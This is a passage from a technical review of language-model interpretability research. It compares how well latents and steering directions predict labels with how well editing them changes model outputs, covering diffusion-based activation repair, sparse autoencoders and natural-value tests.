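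| Measure | Two sets of real activations | Sparse autoencoder | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, 1-billion model | 0.22 | 1.99 | 0.53 |
| Fréchet distance, 8-billion model | 2.60 | 6.91 | 5.93 |
| Rise in prediction loss, 8-billion model | – | 0.198 | 0.051 |

The Fréchet distance comparison favours the autoencoder, because it started from real activations while the diffusion model generated its activations from pure noise. In the larger model, the generated activations were still much further from real ones than two sets of real activations were from each other. The Fréchet distance also compares only means and correlations, so a low value would not rule out a hidden pathway.

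Repairing the activations improved steering. Luo and colleagues steered the larger base model along 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder, and the chat version towards three personas. In both cases, a language-model judge rated the text from repaired activations as expressing more of the intended concept at the same level of fluency. For positive sentiment in the smaller model, the repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation. Edits within a latent's natural range are probably much smaller, so the repair might not help a supervised VAE much.

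#### How a repair can change the result

The examples show that text can be fluent without expressing the intended sentiment. Luo and colleagues steered the larger model towards positive sentiment after the words "Also last year, the government announced plans". Without the repair, the model generated "to build a new" followed by a 1 and a long run of zeros. With the repair and a stronger edit, it generated a description of a new railway line 1,000 km long, which is far more readable but hardly more positive. The repair doesn't always remove the sentiment, since the repaired text for another opening recommended a "great book".

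A simplified case shows what a repair of this kind does to an edit. Suppose natural activations follow a normal distribution, scaled so that each entry has a standard deviation of 1, and the diffusion model has learned it perfectly. In a direction where natural activations have a standard deviation of σ, the repair keeps on average a fraction

σ / √(σ² + 1)

of the edit. For σ = 3 it keeps 95%, and for σ = 0.1 only 10%. An edit along a direction in which natural activations hardly vary therefore almost disappears, even if the network uses that direction.

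The repair can also create an effect where there was none. In the earlier two-entry example, h₁ (enthusiastic wording) and h₂ (liking the meal) have a correlation of 0.8, but the output depends only on h₁. With autoencoder B, raising the supervised latent by 2 raised only h₂, so the output correctly stayed the same.

To apply the formula, we split that edit into two parts. Along the direction in which both entries rise together, the natural variance is 1.8 and the repair keeps 80%. Along the direction in which one rises as the other falls, the variance is 0.2 and it keeps 41%. Adding the parts back together gives these changes, relative to repairing the unedited activation with the same noise:

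| | Change in h₁ | Change in h₂ | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit without repair | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Edit with repair | 0.39 | 1.21 | 0.79 |

The repair has removed about 40% of the requested change and added some enthusiasm, because reviewers who like a meal usually write enthusiastically. The output now rises as the label predicts, although the network still doesn't use h₂. A real diffusion model won't follow this formula exactly, but it is meant to restore natural combinations, so it will tend to add whatever usually accompanies the edited property.

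An experimenter who repairs decoded activations should also repair the unedited reconstruction and use it as the baseline. Re-encoding the repaired activation would show which latents the repair changed. If the effect appears only after the repair, and residual latents have changed along with the supervised one, the residual latents may be causing it. If a moderate edit works without the repair, and the repair changes little, an unrealistic activation is less likely to explain the effect.

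Using the diffusion model to detect unnatural activations may be safer than using it to change them. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss could flag unusual activations, though they leave this for future work. A VAE's likelihood estimate has been higher for visibly bad images than for real ones, so an experimenter would first need to confirm that the diffusion loss is high for edits already known to be unnatural. The diffusion model also processes each token separately, so its loss could be low for a positive activation at the last token of a review even if the activations at every earlier token were still those of a negative review.

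## Experiments comparing label prediction with the effect of an edit

An edit may leave the output unchanged even when the decoded activation is realistic, because the network may not use the information the latent encodes. Several studies have measured both how well a latent or direction predicts a label and how editing that same latent or direction affects the output.

Most of these experiments use sparse autoencoders or single directions in activation space, and none edits a supervised VAE. Their methods carry over to a VAE, but their effect sizes may not, because the change a nonlinear decoder makes depends on the prompt.

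### The first comparisons

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions with the operator first, and a small fragment of English. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the first layer's output and looked for latents that matched known properties of the text. In the arithmetic language, one latent was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. In the English fragment, they found latents for each part of speech.

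They then held one latent at a fixed value for every token while the model generated text, and inserted the decoded result as a replacement edit. Fixing the counter latent should have made the model stop too early or too late, but four unfinished sequences needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model wrote exactly that many at every setting. Fixing the adjective latent had no visible effect on the mix of parts of speech. The model completes nearly all its sequences correctly, so it almost certainly keeps count somehow. Other latents may therefore have carried the same information.

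Menon and colleagues also tried adding a loss term that involves the rest of the network. Let g(l) be the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens when it continues from the decoded latents l. For two tokens in the same sequence with similar latents l₁ and l₂, and a random λ between 0 and 1, the term is the mean squared difference between

g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂).

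The term is small when moving the latents part of the way from one token to another moves the output the same fraction of the way. With this term, editing the adjective latent did shift the model's mix of parts of speech in the predicted direction. But the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply as soon as the mix shifted.

The term favours latents with a nearly linear effect on the output. It produced latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, whose possible next words are the same wherever they occur. It produced none for nouns, whose next words depend on their role in the sentence, and none in the other two languages. A supervised VAE trained this way might also do badly on concepts the network handles differently depending on context.

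In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) applied several methods using the same encode, edit and decode steps as the test of a supervised latent. They used four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, with 210 open-ended prompts and ten topics such as yoga and chess. They measured intervention success rate, the share of outputs that mention the topic, and plotted it against coherence, a language model's score for the text's grammar, consistency and relevance. These scores agreed fairly well with human ratings (correlations of 0.71 to 0.94).

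The logit lens and the tuned lens generally did best. The logit lens uses the model's own output matrix to turn an activation into a score for each token, and the tuned lens applies a learned linear transformation first. They reached success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 while coherence stayed within one point of normal. Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits. The lenses did not outperform ReFT-r1, a dictionary of features trained with labels, which was available only for Gemma 2 2B. Of the methods compared, ReFT-r1 is the closest to a supervised VAE. Asking the model to discuss the topic worked better than any of these methods.

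The probes classified every test sentence correctly for every topic and model, so poor label accuracy can't explain their weak control. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the probes learned spurious correlations in their training sentences. The success measure may also favour the lenses, because it counts a particular word and the lenses edit that word's score.

The lenses' edits were nearly perpendicular to the sparse autoencoders' edits, even when both succeeded. Several unrelated directions can therefore make a model mention yoga, and a successful edit doesn't show which of them, if any, the model uses without an edit.

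### Forecasting an edit from a latent's predictions

Researchers often choose which latents to edit by how well each latent predicts a label. Guo, Li and Chen (*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, 2026) tested this practice on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals and subtracting two-digit numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and another 1,755 to measure the effects of editing them.

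They compared two forecasts of how an edit would change the log-probability of the correct answer. The probe forecast comes from a regression across prompts: if the log-probability is 1 unit higher on prompts where the latent is 1 unit higher, then raising the latent by 1 should add 1. The gradient forecast, which they call attribution, is the chain-rule formula for a small edit, averaged over prompts:

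attribution = average over prompts of ∇m(h) · Δ(h),

where Δ(h) is the change that the edit makes to the activation.

The median attribution was 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the probe's coefficient, depending on the model. For latents chosen by their probe coefficients, the median effect of a small edit matched the attribution to within about 0.1%. These effects were less than 1% as large as the probe predicted.

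When Guo and colleagues set single latents to zero, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of the cases where there was any change, and the probe did so in 17–35%. The probe did worse than guessing partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about 30–37% of the selected latents had an appreciable attribution but a probe prediction near zero. Almost all of these latents were never active at the last token, the only token the probe used.

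In one example, which the researchers picked after seeing the overall results, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the latent ranked first by a standard importance score hardly changed the probability. Zeroing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as long as the first.

Attribution identified the latent with the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 candidate sets, compared with 3 for the importance score and 1 for the probe coefficient. Shu and colleagues chose which LatentGuard latents to edit by their label accuracy, and these results suggest that attribution would have been a better guide. But attribution is reliable only for moderate edits. At five times a latent's largest natural value, most effects differed from the attribution by more than 50%.

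Attribution also works for a VAE, with Δ(h) = D(z') − D(z), and needs only one backward pass per prompt. But the experimenter has to multiply Δ(h) by the output's gradient for each prompt before averaging. Suppose an edit raises one entry of the activation by 1 in half of the reviews, where the output has a slope of +1 in that entry, and lowers it by 1 in the rest, where the slope is −1. The output rises by 1 for every review, but the average change in the entry and the average slope are both zero. A fixed steering vector avoids this problem because its Δ is the same for every prompt.

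### Testing with natural values

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, distinguish four claims about a feature:

- Association: it tracks the concept.
- Control: editing it changes the behaviour.
- Sufficiency: its natural values are enough to reproduce the behaviour.
- Use: the network's own computation depends on it.

The experimenters test sufficiency and use on pairs of prompts, such as a question about a film the model knows and a similar question about one it doesn't. Installation copies the feature's value from the prompt that shows the behaviour into the one that doesn't, and removal does the reverse. Both results are fractions of the natural difference between the prompts. In a rescue test, the experimenters first edit an earlier layer in a way that changes both the feature and the behaviour. They then restore the feature and measure what fraction of the change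 in behaviour this undoes.

In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the behaviour was declining to answer for lack of knowledge. The model did this on 30% of questions about known entities and 74.75% of questions about unknown ones, a gap of 44.75 points. Installing the value of a known–unknown direction raised the rate for known entities from 30% to 70%, so the sufficiency is 40/44.75 = 0.89. Removing it lowered the rate for unknown entities by only 3 points, or 0.07 of the gap.

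| Feature edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 subject–verb agreement latents, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |

A model may use a direction or latent even when its removal and rescue fractions are low, because other tokens may carry the same information and later layers may compensate. So the Llama direction could matter more than its fraction of 0.07 suggests. The estimates for single latents are also imprecise. The 95% interval for installing the unknown-entity latent runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so this latent doesn't carry most of the difference but might carry a third of it.

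#### Requested and achieved values

Che and Li also re-encoded the edited activations to measure the resulting latent values. Adding one unit of the unknown-entity latent's decoder vector raised the latent's re-encoded value by only 0.28, so they made the edits about 3.5 times as large to compensate. With this correction, target values of 15.54 and 117.8 produced median values of 15.45 and 116.9.

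A closer match to the requested latent values doesn't always make an edit more effective, though. Che and Li inserted the values of the agreement latents in two ways: by adding the decoder's vectors, and by searching for a change to the activation that would make it re-encode to the requested values. The search matched those values almost perfectly, but its installation fraction was 0.80, compared with 0.95 for adding the vectors, and its rescue fraction was 0.56, compared with 0.88. Later layers take the activation as input, not the encoder's output. An experimenter should therefore use re-encoding to detect failed edits, but shouldn't adjust the activation just to make it re-encode to the requested values.

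### Predictive and effective

*Steering the Language Axis* describes a direction that separates languages and controls which one a model writes. For each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it finds the main directions of variation across 20,000 pairs of translated sentences and keeps the one that best separates the two languages. The edit moves activations along this direction by a multiple of the average distance between the languages.

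At layer 18 of Qwen, steering English output towards Chinese by five times that distance made 99.4% of its characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for steps of the same length in random directions. With Chinese prompts, steering towards English reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while random directions reduced it only to 86.6%.

This is strong evidence of control, but an edit of five times the average distance provides little evidence about what the model does at natural values. The removal experiment used a milder edit, which put the activation midway between the two languages. At Qwen's last layer, this edit cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%, and the model mostly wrote English instead. At early and middle layers, it had no effect. The direction therefore seems to matter for the model's ordinary choice of language at the last layer, but there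 is less evidence that it matters at earlier layers.

The agreement latents in Pythia provide better evidence that the network uses them, because their natural values reproduced 95% of the difference between singular and plural sentences. That difference was 7.32 units of verb preference, and random sets of the same size changed it by only 0.28 to 0.65. But earlier researchers had picked these latents for their role in agreement, and the effect required 147 of them at six places in the network, so we can't expect the same from a single latent chosen by its label.

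Shih and colleagues apply the strictest standard. They distinguish three interpretations of an edit that changes the answer:

- Direct output effect: the edit acts at the final output and changes the answer there.
- Downstream control: later layers respond to the edit.
- Computational state: later operations use the edited value as the variable it is supposed to represent.

The hidden bit in the state-tracking models meets the third standard because the models applied the next move to the edited state. A further test copied in a real activation from another sequence, whose own continuation led to a different answer. The model's answer followed the current move in 80% of cases and the other sequence in 20%, so the edit supplied a state rather than a ready-made answer. The original test also worked in a second model family, Mistral, where 93% and 94% of answers followed the edited state.

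### Predictive but ineffective

The known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B is higher for a random known entity than for a random unknown one about 87% of the time. Che and Li tested its effect by asking the model the same questions with a common name and a rare alias, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and "BFP4F". With the common name, the latent was higher and accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points. Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt into the rare-alias prompt recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Both edits were at the same layer and token, so the location doesn't explain why copying the latent's value failed.

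*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) looks for a way to recognise such cases in advance. Across 24 families of concepts and three models, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.86 to 0.90 with how well a linear rule separates the concept in the model's output space. For some concepts, only a nonlinear classifier could find the information, and steering had no effect. The paper suggests that nonlinear methods might still work for these concepts, which would be a good use for a VAE's decoder.

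*When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports another example, in models that reason in continuous vectors before they write any words. Classifiers can predict the task from those vectors, but steering the vectors barely changes the text. The effect is mostly lost when the model switches from vectors to language, so the result depends on whether the experimenter measures the effect before or after the switch.

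### Effective but less predictive

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions for each concept:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d,

where d is the difference between the average activations for the two labels and Σ is the covariance of activations that share a label. With a small λ, the direction is tuned for prediction. As λ grows, it approaches d, the usual steering vector.

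The best direction for predicting a label can differ from the best direction for steering. Suppose a positive label raises h₁ by 1 and leaves h₂ unchanged, and both entries contain noise of equal variance with a correlation of 0.8. The best predictor is h₁ − 0.8h₂, because subtracting 0.8h₂ cancels some of the noise in h₁. But the mean activations for the two labels differ by d = (1, 0), so steering along (1, −0.8) would wrongly change h₂ too. A VAE can handle both tasks, because its encoder can compute h₁ − 0.8h₂ while its decoder changes the activations along (1, 0).

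Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They scaled every edit to have the same effect on the models' predictions for unrelated sentences, so that no direction would appear to steer better just because it disturbed the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to d than the direction that predicted best was. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes steered 27–56% more strongly than d. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for prediction and steering matched.

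The best steering directions are therefore less predictive than others, but they still have some predictive power. The latents that were inactive at the last token in Guo and colleagues' experiments are a clearer example. They would be useless to a classifier that reads only that token, but setting them to zero could still change the answer.

Training can also improve steering while making label prediction somewhat less accurate. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions with a large effect on the output, steering improved substantially, but median label accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

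### Effective by a route the network does not normally use

The unknown-entity latent has a strong effect only at values that never occur naturally. Its median value on questions about unknown entities was 4.8 and its maximum was 31.7. When Che and Li repeated an earlier team's steering, which raised the latent to about 118, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer 79.0% of such questions, up from 33.0%.

They then set the latent to chosen values at a single token, on new questions. At 15.5, near the top of the latent's natural range, the share of questions the model refused rose by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). At 117.8, far above that range, it rose by 12.0 points. As a positive control, they set a direction for refusing instructions to its natural refusal value, and refusals rose by 29 points. The control shows that an edit at a natural value can have a large effect, which setting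 this latent to 15.5 did not.

Shih and colleagues found something similar in a network whose normal computation they had partly mapped. They steered one of their state-tracking models with a function vector, an average of selected attention outputs. This produced the intended next state in 64.3% of cases, compared with 80% when they edited the hidden bit directly. But the steering vector was 2.19 times as long as the direct edit, and the cosine between them was only 0.25. At most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that store the bit. The two edits therefore often gave the same answer through mostly different changes to the activation, though later layers might convert one change into the other.

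In the translation and verb-tense tasks, function vectors lost nearly all their effect at natural size. Shih and colleagues ran two further experiments to examine how the oversized vectors work. In the first, they added a vector and subtracted it a few layers later, and its effect disappeared in all 14 cases. The effect survived only if they subtracted the vector late in the network, so the early layers hadn't turned it into a lasting representation of the task. In the second, they changed which labels stood for the correct answers. The unedited models usually followed the new assignment, but the steering effect did not.

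These experiments show that the feature's natural values at the tested place can't account for the effect, but none of them traces the alternative route. The effect could come from a hidden pathway, or the network may normally spread the same information over several layers or tokens.

### Why results differ between studies

The largest apparent disagreement is over the unknown-entity latent, whose effect ranges from 1.5 to 46 points. Edit size explains only part of this range. The earlier team's steering and the single-token edit both raised the latent to about 117, but the steering raised the rate of declined questions by 46 points and the single-token edit raised it by 12. The main difference is that the steering also edited the later tokens of the prompt. The effect of removing the refusal direction also depends on where it is removed. Removing it at one layer and token lowered refusals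 by 6 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45.

The best layer depends on the task. Steering Qwen from English to Chinese was difficult at layer 12 but worked well at layers 17 to 23, while steering it to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. An experimenter who tested only layer 12 might have concluded that the language direction has no effect.

The measured effect also depends on how a study scores the outputs. The earlier team identified declined answers by matching phrases, which gives a rate of 92.3% under steering. The rate drops to 79.0% when a language model judges the content of the same responses. The share of Chinese characters can also mislead, because a model that endlessly repeats one Chinese character scores 100%. *Steering the Language Axis* therefore also measures repetition, and it warns against steering at the last layer, where the output often becomes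 a repeating loop.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Shih and colleagues' Qwen task vector outperformed a random direction but not a vector for a different task.

Some studies may also be comparing predictors of very different quality. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions that predict when a model will give in and change its answer. Removing directions with validation scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although even the weaker one predicted significantly better than chance. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced answer changes by 4.8 points. The paper suggests that many reported probes are too weak to make an effect likely. Weak probes can't be the whole explanation, since Bhalla and colleagues' probes made no errors and still needed large edits.
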